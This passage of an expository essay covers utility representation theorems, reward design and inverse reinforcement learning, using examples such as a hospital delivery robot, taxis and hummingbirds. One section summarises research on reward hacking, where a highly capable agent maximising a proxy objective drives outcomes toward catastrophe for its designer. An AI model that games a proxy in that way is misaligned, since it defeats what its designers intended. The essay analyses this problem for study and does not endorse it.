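This means that putting the same step t before two futures A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ: u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)). The step may shrink the difference, but never increases or reverses it.

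They prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility u, with a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step t such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. The empty history has utility 0, so the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. They also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

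Suppose a hospital's delivery robot may have to wait a minute for the lift. Delivering a parcel has utility 10, returning without delivering it has utility 2, and waiting has a reward of −1. If γ is 0.9 for the wait, then waiting and delivering has utility −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and waiting and returning has −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The wait multiplies the difference in utility between delivering and returning by 0.9, from 8 to 7.2.

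Suppose the designer wants the robot to spread its traffic by turning left at one junction and right at the next, in either order. The better second turn is then the opposite of the first. No Markov reward for turns can express this, because under such a reward the first turn can't change how the options for the second are ranked. The designer can solve this by including the previous turn in the description of the current step, much as Savage replaced the consequence "a bathing suit" with "a refreshing swim".

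Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a result they published with several colleagues in 2021. Every finite environment of the standard kind has at least one division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can reproduce. Some of these cases are like the robot's turns. In others, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude the second kind by assumption, because they compare policies only by the histories they produce. For them, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its histories always rank at least as high. Abel and Ho call this a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several.

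Abel and Ho also compare a reward function to a sentence and the preference relation to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, but a whole reward function, together with a rule for adding up rewards, ranks the agent's policies. Designers have practical reasons to choose one form of reward over another. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods for calculating the best behaviour. The reactor's squared errors are convenient because they lead to a simple rule. A designer who writes x² may not think that an error of two degrees is four times as bad as an error of one.

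### The designer chooses and the agent maximizes

Bowling and colleagues also consider the case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the maximizing. Suppose the robot's camera can detect only that the robot has put down a parcel of medicine, while the designer also hears from the ward whether the medicine was still cold. The designer's preferences are over histories of what the designer observes. If they satisfy the five axioms, a reward based on those observations expresses the preferences, and the designer can send that reward to the robot.

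The axioms then apply to the designer. The reward can represent the designer's goal correctly even if the robot has no preferences and no way to detect whether the medicine is cold. The robot may still learn badly, or the training may produce a system that pursues a different goal.

Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that people often violate the axioms. They say that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, and that their theorem assumes people can state their goals rationally. This is a good reply if only the agent's behaviour is inconsistent, but a designer's preferences can violate the axioms too. A designer who would make Allais's pair of choices on the robot's behalf can't express those preferences as a reward unless she describes the outcomes more fully.

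Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, also derives rewards from a designer's preferences, but these are preferences over what he calls prospects. A prospect is a state together with a policy for acting from then on. An agent only ever chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, so its choices can't show whether it prefers a good policy in a bad situation to a bad policy in a good one. Pitis therefore imagines someone choosing between lotteries over prospects from behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. A designer is partly in this position, because she can set the agent's internal state, including its beliefs about what has happened so far, but not the state of the world outside it.

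Pitis applies a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to these lotteries and adds three more. Under the first, two policies that lead to identical behaviour from the same state are equally good. Under the second, a ranking of plans made before an action stays the same after the action, until the environment's response is known. Under the third, what happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference now. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of a prospect is the immediate reward plus a discount multiplied by the expected utility of what follows.

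Pitis's discount can vary with the state and the action, as it can for Bowling and colleagues, but it can exceed 1 at some steps as long as it eventually reduces the weight given to the distant future. Pitis argues against capping it at 1. The usual argument for a cap depends on what would happen if the agent repeated the same step forever, and he points out that this may be impossible, as it is for most moves in chess.

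Most reinforcement learning uses a single fixed discount, and Pitis gives an example of preferences that this can't represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. The designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path forever, 50 to staying on the high path and 0 to staying on the middle path. She also assigns utilities to plans that begin higher up and jump down later. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the utilities of these plans are −3 for each step on the high path and −2 for each step on the middle one. The discounted sum of these rewards is −30 for staying on the high path forever and −20 for staying on the middle path, which reverses the designer's ranking of these two paths.

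A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. Pitis proves that if a best policy exists, then for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to the best policy in every state and to any single action followed by the best policy. But the same reward function may rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters because learning systems often don't find the best policy. An agent on the cliff that never learned to jump would do worse by the designer's standard if it moved from the high path to the middle one, even though its total reward would rise.

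### Limits and priorities

Designers often want to set a limit on an outcome instead of specifying how to trade it off against others. Suppose a taxi company wants its driverless cars to use as little energy as possible while arriving late on no more than 10 per cent of trips. Cars on route A use 5 units of energy and are never late. Cars on route B use 3 units but are late 20 per cent of the time, so the company prefers A.

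Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a car takes the chosen route or a third route that uses 5 units and is never late. Choosing A now uses 5 units on average, with no late trips. Choosing B uses 4 units on average, with 10 per cent of trips late, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers B. This violates independence, since the third route is the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages can't always be expressed as a single reward. Replacing the limit with a penalty for lateness would change the company's goal.

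Other designers want one aim to have complete priority over another. To allow this, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The resulting utility has two parts, so the agent first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster and considers expected reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but it pursues the reward when it starts from a point where both routes are equally dangerous.

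These preferences still satisfy independence, and the paper shows that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, which is an advantage over limits on averages. But complete priority is very demanding. If a taxi could lower the chance of a fatal crash by one in a trillion by staying in the garage, it would have to stay there whatever its passengers needed. Most companies would probably prefer a very large but finite penalty for crashes, which is consistent with continuity. People seem to weigh their own deaths in the same way, since they will accept the small risk of being killed crossing a street to pick up ten dollars.

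### What the designer wrote and what the designer wanted

The main strength of the engineering reading is that the designer's purpose is often on record. The reactor's cost function shows whether the engineer chose k = 1.5 to protect the lining or chose badly, which nobody could tell from the temperature. This evidence doesn't require the controller to have a mind, or even to store the cost function. The first designer's finished controller might contain only the number 3. But the record describes the designer's purpose, and the machine's users may have others.

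The designer may also have written a cost that doesn't match what she wants. In the reactor, the cost 3x² + u² is the same whether the mixture is five degrees too hot or five degrees too cold. If overheating could burst the vessel while a cold mixture only spoils a batch, a controller that minimizes this cost perfectly still does something the engineer wouldn't want. No theorem about the written cost can reveal this mistake, because that cost doesn't represent the engineer's preferences.

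*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds this gap into its model. One reward function represents the designer's real preferences between outcomes. The agent never has direct access to that function. It maximizes a proxy, which the designer might write in code or a program might learn from people's choices. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way its designer didn't intend. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

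They worry about very capable agents, and compare a robot that acts at random with a highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal. The first will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but safe. The second could rearrange the world to suit its goal, which would probably be terrible for the designer. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold between these two results. Under their conditions, almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. If she supplies it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, for example, each choice conveys at most one bit.

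The proof makes the worry precise, but it assumes that the agent knows its environment, that it finds the policy that exactly maximizes the proxy, that the objective never changes, and that arbitrary goals are far more dangerous than random behaviour. The last assumption is plausible for a robot that can do almost anything, but not for the reactor's controller, which can only heat and cool. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a system is trained to imitate what people do.

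Designers can also try to write better objectives. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for people who aren't experts. The designer first breaks the task into basic aims and chooses a way to measure each one. An algorithm then selects a smaller set of these measurements to use in the reward. Finally, the designer compares possible courses of events, and these comparisons determine how much weight each measurement gets.

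The last step works much like finding the shopper's switching point. Suppose a taxi is designed to minimize w times the length of the trip in minutes, plus the units of energy it uses. If the designer prefers a trip of 10 minutes and 6 units to one of 14 minutes and 4 units, then w must be above 0.5. If she also prefers 14 minutes and 4 units to 12 minutes and 6 units, w must be below 1. Further comparisons can narrow the range as far as she likes, but they can't show that she also cares about noise if nobody measured it.

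## How far choices fix the utility function

Each time the taxi designer compared two trips, she narrowed the range of weights that could represent her preferences. Enough comparisons would have left a single value, but only because she had already decided that the cost was w times the minutes plus the units of energy. Similarly, we can infer a good deal about someone's utilities from her choices if we represent her as maximizing a probability-weighted average, but the choices don't establish that we have to represent her that way.

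The shopper's utilities for fish, pasta and soup were 1, 0.7 and 0. Going from soup to pasta raises her utility by 0.7, and going from pasta to fish raises it by 0.3. Positive affine transformations leave the ratio between these increases unchanged, but this does not by itself show that getting pasta instead of soup matters more to her than getting fish instead of pasta.

### The same choices from a different rule

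That conclusion doesn't follow if she is like the cautious shopper, who made the same choices between gambles by averaging the square roots of her strengths of desire. Those strengths (w = u²) were 1 for fish, 0.49 for pasta and 0 for soup.

| | Pasta instead of soup | Fish instead of pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in u | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Increase in w | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The step from soup to pasta is much larger than the other step on u, but slightly smaller on w. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result is consistent with this, because it covers only functions whose plain averages represent her choices.

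Any strictly increasing function f would work as well as squaring, provided that the shopper maximizes the expected value of f⁻¹(w), where w = f(u). So if we don't assume a particular decision rule, her choices fix only the order of the outcomes themselves. Economists disagree about how much this matters for welfare. Harsanyi used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to add up people's gains, and Sen and John Weymark objected.

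Someone who holds the choice-summary view can ignore w. On that view, 0.7 being more than 0.3 means only that the shopper prefers pasta for certain to an even chance of fish or soup, which is true of both shoppers. But w is a problem for people who want the number to measure something more than preferences.

### Leonard and Maurice

Degrees of belief have the same problem. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda described two men, Leonard and Maurice, whose preferences are identical and satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Leonard's degrees of belief are probabilities, and he maximizes expected utility. Where Leonard has degree of belief p, Maurice has 9p + 1, so Maurice believes impossibilities to degree 1 and certainties to degree 10.

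Maurice also has his own rule for valuing an option. For each event, he multiplies his degree of belief in it by the utility of what he would get if it happened, then subtracts that utility. He adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, he maximizes the sum of b(E)u − u over the events E, while Leonard maximizes the sum of p(E)u.

Suppose both men are deciding whether to take an umbrella, with the utilities from the first section: 5 for carrying it, 10 for walking dry without it, and 0 for getting wet.

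| | Leonard | Maurice |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief in rain | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Degree of belief in no rain | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Value of taking the umbrella | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45 |
| Value of leaving it | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36 |

Both men take the umbrella. Since b is 9p + 1, bu − u equals 9pu for each event. Maurice's totals are therefore always nine times Leonard's, so the two men always make the same choice.

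Maurice's degrees of belief don't add up as probabilities do, even allowing for their longer scale. His beliefs in rain and in no rain add up to 11, but his belief that one or the other will happen is only 10. So he couldn't use Leonard's rule, which would give taking the umbrella a value of 55 if he counted rain and no rain separately, but 50 if he counted them as one certain event. His own rule gives 45 either way.

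Savage proved that exactly one probability function fits a person's preferences if we assume that the person maximizes expected utility. Without that assumption, the same preferences can also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability.

### Four views of the two men

Zynda considered four positions. An eliminativist thinks that degrees of belief don't exist, so neither man has any and theorists should stop attributing them. An antirealist keeps using the numbers because they help us interpret what the men do. The antirealist says we may describe both men as having probabilities if that is convenient, but nothing about either man makes this description truer than the other.

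A weak realist thinks that both men have real degrees of belief, but that only the features shared by every workable description are real. Leonard's numbers (0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain) and Maurice's (6.4 and 4.6) are both higher for rain, so both men really are more confident of rain. But only Leonard's numbers add up as probabilities do, so this feature belongs to the description and not to the beliefs. On this view, Leonard and Maurice have the same beliefs. A strong realist thinks that their beliefs could differ even if no preference would ever show it, and therefore needs evidence about beliefs besides preferences.

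Zynda favoured weak realism. He combined it with the philosopher Patrick Maher's idea that we attribute probabilities and utilities to people mainly to make sense of their preferences. Zynda concluded that degree of belief becomes purely ordinal, meaning that it only ranks events by confidence.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft on Elliott's website, defends a different position, called structural realism. If we join a rod of 2 metres to one of 3 metres, we get a rod of 5 metres. We could instead record each length as a power of ten, so that the rods measure 100 and 1,000, and multiply to get 100,000 for the joined rod. Both scales put the rods in the same order, but only on the first do we add the numbers. Nobody would conclude that only the order of lengths is real, because changing the scale changes the numbers and the rule for combining them but leaves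 the rods as they were.

On this view, Maurice's numbers and his odd rule are Leonard's beliefs in another format. The two men have the same beliefs and desires, and these are still real causes of preference, so the view is not antirealist. The draft proposes a test for such cases, which Leonard and Maurice pass. We must be able to translate each belief function and each utility function number by number, independently of each other, so that every combination yields the same preferences as before.

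Some other pairs of people make the same choices but differ in their psychology. Suppose a third man believes in rain to degree 0.36 and in no rain to degree 0.16. When he values gambles, he gives the better outcome a weight equal to the square root of his belief in it, and the worse outcome the remaining weight. His weights match Leonard's probabilities, so he chooses as Leonard does. But his attitude to risk, unlike Maurice's subtraction, is a separate part of his psychology, which could change while his beliefs stayed the same.

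This seems right about Maurice, and it also clarifies the case of the two shoppers. Replacing u with its square and then averaging the square roots of the new values is a translation too. If strength of desire affected only choices between gambles, the cautious shopper would be the ordinary shopper described differently. She differs only if something else, such as how far she would walk for pasta, gives strength of desire an independent scale.

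### Does simplicity favour probabilities?

Leonard's rule is simpler than Maurice's, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. One might therefore say we have good reason to believe that both men have probabilities.

The appeal to simplicity works only if the two descriptions are rival hypotheses. If they are the same beliefs in two formats, simplicity is a good reason to write 0.6 instead of 6.4, but it is not evidence about the men, just as the convenience of metres is not evidence about rods. Even if the descriptions are rivals, the men may not use the formula that is simpler on paper. Engineers often store the logarithms of probabilities in a machine, because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small numbers. A theorist who knew only the machine's choices and preferred the most familiar formula would be wrong about what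 it stores.

Alan Hájek gave another reply in 2008, which he called "flat-footed". The claim that rational degrees of belief are probabilities refers to the standard axioms of probability, which Maurice's numbers violate. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that only numbers can obey those axioms and beliefs aren't numbers, so the claim has to mean that some probability function can accurately represent a rational person's beliefs. That can be true of Maurice even if 9p + 1 also represents his beliefs accurately.

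### When a prize is worth more in one state

Simplicity is a less reliable guide when the descriptions really differ. Suppose that next year a euro will be worth either $2 or $1. A woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the euro is worth $2 and one that pays $100 if it is worth $1. If a dollar matters equally to her in both cases, she must think them equally probable.

But perhaps she plans to spend the money in France. The $100 would buy €50 if the euro is strong and €100 if it is weak. If a euro is worth the same to her in both cases, a dollar is worth twice as much to her when the euro is weak. Her indifference now implies that she thinks a strong euro is twice as likely as a weak one.

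No choice between dollar tickets can distinguish these explanations. Let x be her payment if the euro is strong and y her payment if it is weak. If both states have probability ½, a ticket's expected utility is ½u(x) + ½u(y). If a strong euro has probability ⅔ and utility is doubled when the euro is weak, the expected utility is ⅔u(x) + ⅓ × 2u(y). This is always four thirds of the first figure, so the ranking of tickets is the same. For example, if utility equals the dollar amount, a ticket with x = 80 and y = 20 has an expected utility of 50 in the first case and about 66.7 in the second.

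Savage's postulates don't exclude the second explanation. They require her ranking of prizes to be the same whichever state obtains, and doubling all the utilities in one state doesn't change that ranking. His theorem gives her unique probabilities only if we also assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example of two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate, in which the "unique" probability function depends on which currency we treat as having constant value.

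Unlike in the case of Leonard and Maurice, the two explanations attribute clearly different beliefs to the woman, since only one has her expecting a strong euro. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accordingly treats state-dependent utility as a real difference rather than a change of format. Assuming constant utility because it is simpler would also be a mistake. Someone who pays a lot for insurance against losing her job may think she will probably lose it, or may just know how badly she would need the money.

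*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) recovers the probabilities in such cases by adding the preferences that the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. We could ask the woman to suppose that a strong and a weak euro were equally probable. If she would still be indifferent between the two $100 tickets, a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, and her actual probabilities are ½ and ½. If she would instead need $200 in the strong state to match $100 in the weak one, a dollar is worth half as much to her when the euro is strong. Her actual indifference then implies a probability of ⅔ for a strong euro and ⅓ for a weak one.

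This restores a unique answer, provided that her hypothetical preferences are consistent with her actual ones, as the axioms require. But an economist who accepts only observed choices as evidence can't use the hypothetical ones, because nobody can make the woman choose as though she had a different opinion about the euro.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Similar problems arise when researchers watch someone act over many steps and try to infer the reward. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report that, in each, many reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Kalman had earlier raised a problem of the same kind when he asked which costs make a control law optimal.

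Suppose the hospital's delivery robot goes from the pharmacy to the lift and then to the ward, where its task ends. Its discount factor is 0.9 per step. It might get a reward of 10 for reaching the ward and nothing for reaching the lift, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or it might get 4.5 for reaching the lift and 5 for going on to the ward, for a total of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Suppose the second reward function also subtracts 5 for returning to the pharmacy. A round trip to the lift then earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

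The general method is called potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R for going from s to s′ by

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. In the example, Φ is 5 at the lift and 0 elsewhere. Whatever a step adds for arriving somewhere, the next step takes away for leaving, so the total for any run changes only by −Φ at its starting point. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment. Designers can therefore use shaping to help a robot learn, but an observer can't tell from the best behaviour whether they did.

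*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how precisely different kinds of evidence can identify a reward function, assuming the observer has unlimited data and knows the environment. The table gives four of the paper's results.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that the evidence can't detect |
|---|---|
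| All the best actions in every state | any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The actions of an agent that makes random errors of a known kind | shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Rankings of lotteries over whole runs | shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, multiplying by a positive number, and changes to steps that no run can reach |
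| Error-prone comparisons between pieces of runs | changes to steps that are impossible |

The row on lotteries repeats von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result. Shaping adds a constant to the utility of every run, and multiplying the rewards changes the unit of utility.

Errors help fix the utility function because the model assumes people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value. With one setting of the model, someone picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and 88 per cent of the time if it is better by 2. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much better one option is, whereas the choices of someone who never made a mistake would show only which option is better. But these conclusions depend on the exact form of error the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to match it.

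Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. If we only want another robot to behave well in the same hospital, any reward function whose best policy is the right one will do. The ambiguity can matter when we use the reward somewhere else. Suppose the lift goes to ward A or ward B with equal chance. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B have the same average as 5 for each, so we can't tell from the robot's choice to take the lift which reward function is correct. In a new building where the lift goes to A nine times in ten, the first reward function gives an average of 9 and the second gives 5.

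Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives the action that average there. This result holds only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, the observer can no longer shift reward between an action's possible outcomes, but shaping is still possible.

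### What makes the inferred reward unique

More data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, in a fixed environment with a known discount, the behaviour of an agent with the standard random errors identifies rewards for actions only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, and adds that rewards for events the agent never encounters are also undetermined.

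Researchers therefore add an assumption. Economists often assume that one action has a reward of zero in every state. If we assume this about waiting in the robot's case, we can rule out the shaped version, where waiting at the lift has a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and keep the version with 10 for the ward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the idea with an "anchor function", which fixes the average reward of a reference policy in each state. It proves that only one reward function then fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as a reward function that is zero almost everywhere. This would also favour the version with a single reward at the ward.

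*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a constraint as selecting a unique representative from the reward functions that produce the same behaviour. That is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the representative is the true reward function. If the designer penalized waiting at the lift because the robot blocks the doors, setting the reward for waiting to zero gives a unique but false answer.

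Watching agents in different circumstances is more informative. Suppose the robot could also leave the parcel at reception, for an immediate reward of 6. With a discount of 0.9, the trip to the ward is worth 9 under both reward functions, so the robot goes to the ward either way. A second robot has the same rewards but a discount of 0.5. If the only reward on the way to the ward is 10 at the end, the trip is worth 5 to this robot, and it will stop at reception. If the rewards are 4.5 and then 5, the trip is worth 7, and it will go on to the ward. An observer can therefore use the second robot's choice to tell the two reward functions apart, which the first robot's behaviour did not allow.

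*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for recovering a reward function from the behaviour of two experts. The experts share the reward function, make random errors of a known form, and have different environments or discount factors. Each expert's behaviour gives an expression for the reward that contains one unknown value for each state. Setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations with 2n unknowns, where n is the number of states. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of that system has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because adding the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change either expert's behaviour.

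The condition can't hold if the state includes something the agent can't affect, such as the weather. The hospital robot's designer might add a bonus for every sunny day. The robot would get the same bonus whichever way it went, so an observer couldn't detect the bonus from the robot's choices, however many robots and climates they studied. Rolland and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes avoid such problems by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features. This leaves fewer unknowns, but if the designer cares about something that isn't among the features, the recovered weights will be wrong.

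How much uniqueness matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Economists often want to predict the effects of an untried policy, such as a large cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. To do this, they need an estimate of what car buyers want as well as a record of purchases under the old tax. Computer scientists more often want to train a system to act as people do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This improvement didn't require the inferred preferences to be the only ones that fit the trips.

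### Goals and mistakes

The methods above assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, including the form of any errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation but has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

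Suppose a father loses at chess to his daughter every evening. He may want to win and play badly, or want her to win and play cleverly. Any reward function fits his moves if we pair it with a planner that produces those moves whatever the reward is. Unlike with the two robots, watching him in more situations doesn't help, because such a planner can produce his behaviour in all of them.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner together with a reward. Three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

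- The father has a reward of 0 for everything, and his planner always produces the moves he makes.
- He gets a reward of 1 for each move he actually makes and 0 for any other, and his planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward.
- He gets −1 for each move he actually makes and 0 for any other, and his planner picks the move with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate his moves, and these three contain little more than that. The one that assigns a reward of 1 to each move he actually made is like the reactor's cost (u + 1.5x)², which measured only how far u departed from the rule u = −1.5x.

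Simplicity also can't separate a goal from its opposite. Suppose we start with any sensible account of what the father wants and how he errs, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before acting. The new account predicts exactly the same moves, and its program is only slightly longer. A machine that tried to help him from his behaviour alone could therefore do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function that fits his behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

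The formal results depend on the programming language, since in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the operations they use, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. Their claim that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which of Allais's choices were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The result about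 opposite goals doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

People nevertheless judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, if we assume that people groan at their mistakes, and the father groans when he loses his queen, we can conclude that he was trying to keep it. But we couldn't have learned that assumption just by watching him, because the groan is itself behaviour, and for any reward there is a planner that could produce it.

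## Does maximizing some utility rule out any behaviour?

The father who loses at chess could have any goal, because the observer was free to choose how his goals led to his moves. Even if we remove that freedom by requiring that he maximize expected utility without mistakes, we can still choose how to describe the outcomes. If losing on Monday after an early blunder counts as a different outcome from losing on Tuesday in an endgame, nothing he does on one evening can conflict with what he does on another. Critics conclude that the theory is empty, since every pattern of choice maximizes some utility if we describe the outcomes finely enough.

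### Two ways of staying at home

The philosopher John Broome imagined a man whose preferences form a cycle. He prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if he has to choose between the Alps and home, he goes climbing, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

The man can reply that he has four options, because staying at home is restful after turning down Rome but cowardly after turning down the Alps. He ranks the restful stay first, then Rome, then the Alps, then the cowardly stay, and this ranking has no cycle.

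Anyone could make the same reply. If the description of each option includes what the chooser turned down to get it, no option ever appears in two different choices, and transitivity rules out no observable behaviour. We can't simply ban such descriptions, since some are reasonable, such as the one Savage needed for his picnicker's bathing suit.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the day of the week usually isn't. The philosopher Susan Hurley likewise argued that we can interpret people's preferences only if there are limits on what they can intelligibly care about, because otherwise we could explain away any apparent inconsistency.

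Broome's rule gives the axioms content, but it requires economists, who usually take people's tastes as given, to decide first which tastes are reasonable. The philosopher James Dreier suggested asking the man whether he really distinguishes the two ways of staying at home. If he says he doesn't, he is inconsistent. This seems a sensible test for people, but it relies on what they say as well as what they choose.

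### Three kinds of flower

We can't ask a hummingbird Dreier's question. In the late 1990s the biologists Hurly and Oseen let wild hummingbirds feed from artificial flowers that gave the same amount of nectar on average but differed in how much it varied. The birds preferred no variation to medium variation when only those two types were available, but preferred medium variation when there were three types. No single ranking of the flower types fits both results, because it would have to put no variation both above and below medium variation.

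We could treat "medium variation, with two other types nearby" as a separate outcome. A utility function would then fit the birds' choices, but it would also have fitted if they had done the opposite.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, offer a more informative explanation for such results. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but have to train animals by exposing them to the options repeatedly. Birds trained with three options may therefore end up hungrier or better fed than birds trained with two. Hunger can be a good reason to choose differently, as it is for the small winter bird under the energy budget rule.

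Experiments with starlings showed that adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices, and that a difference in the birds' state can produce this apparent irrationality. The experiments didn't involve hummingbirds, so they don't establish what caused Hurly and Oseen's result. But the explanation could be proved wrong, because it predicts that the reversal should disappear if experimenters keep the hummingbirds equally well fed.

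This is close to Broome's rule, with survival in place of rationality. A biologist has an independent reason to count energy reserves as part of the outcome, and can measure them separately from the birds' choices. If she instead inferred the birds' hunger from the flowers they chose, she could again explain any choice they made.

### A goal for every deterministic system

If we may attribute any goals and beliefs to a system, then maximizing some utility provably rules out no behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider systems that receive an input and produce an output at each step. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the paper, an observer attributes to the system a goal, which is an event called success, and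 a belief about its environment, which may be false. The attribution is consistent if the system's behaviour maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once.

They prove that for every deterministic system there is a goal and an environment for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal. They use an environment in which one wrong move makes later success impossible. For example, a toy robot might turn left when its light sensor is on and right when it is off. In its environment, the light goes on and off at random, each correct turn has an even chance of bringing success, and the first wrong turn removes all later chances. The toy is certain to succeed eventually. A robot that made its first wrong turn on the third step would have had only two chances, so it would succeed with probability 3/4. The same construction works for a toy with the opposite wiring. As with the reactor cost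 function that measured only departure from a rule, the goal is simply to follow the rule.

A system that behaves randomly can't be uniquely optimal in this framework. If tossing a coin between left and right is an optimal policy, then always turning left must do equally well. Even this restriction can disappear when memory is limited. Suppose a driver gets home only by taking the second of two identical exits, and can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He never gets home if he always exits or never exits, but tossing a fair coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. This is called the absent-minded driver problem, and McGregor and colleagues use a version of it.

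Requiring the system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it learns doesn't exclude the silly attributions, at least for systems without such limits. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some environment at the start, then whatever happens, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, except that the system has to assume it hasn't succeeded yet.

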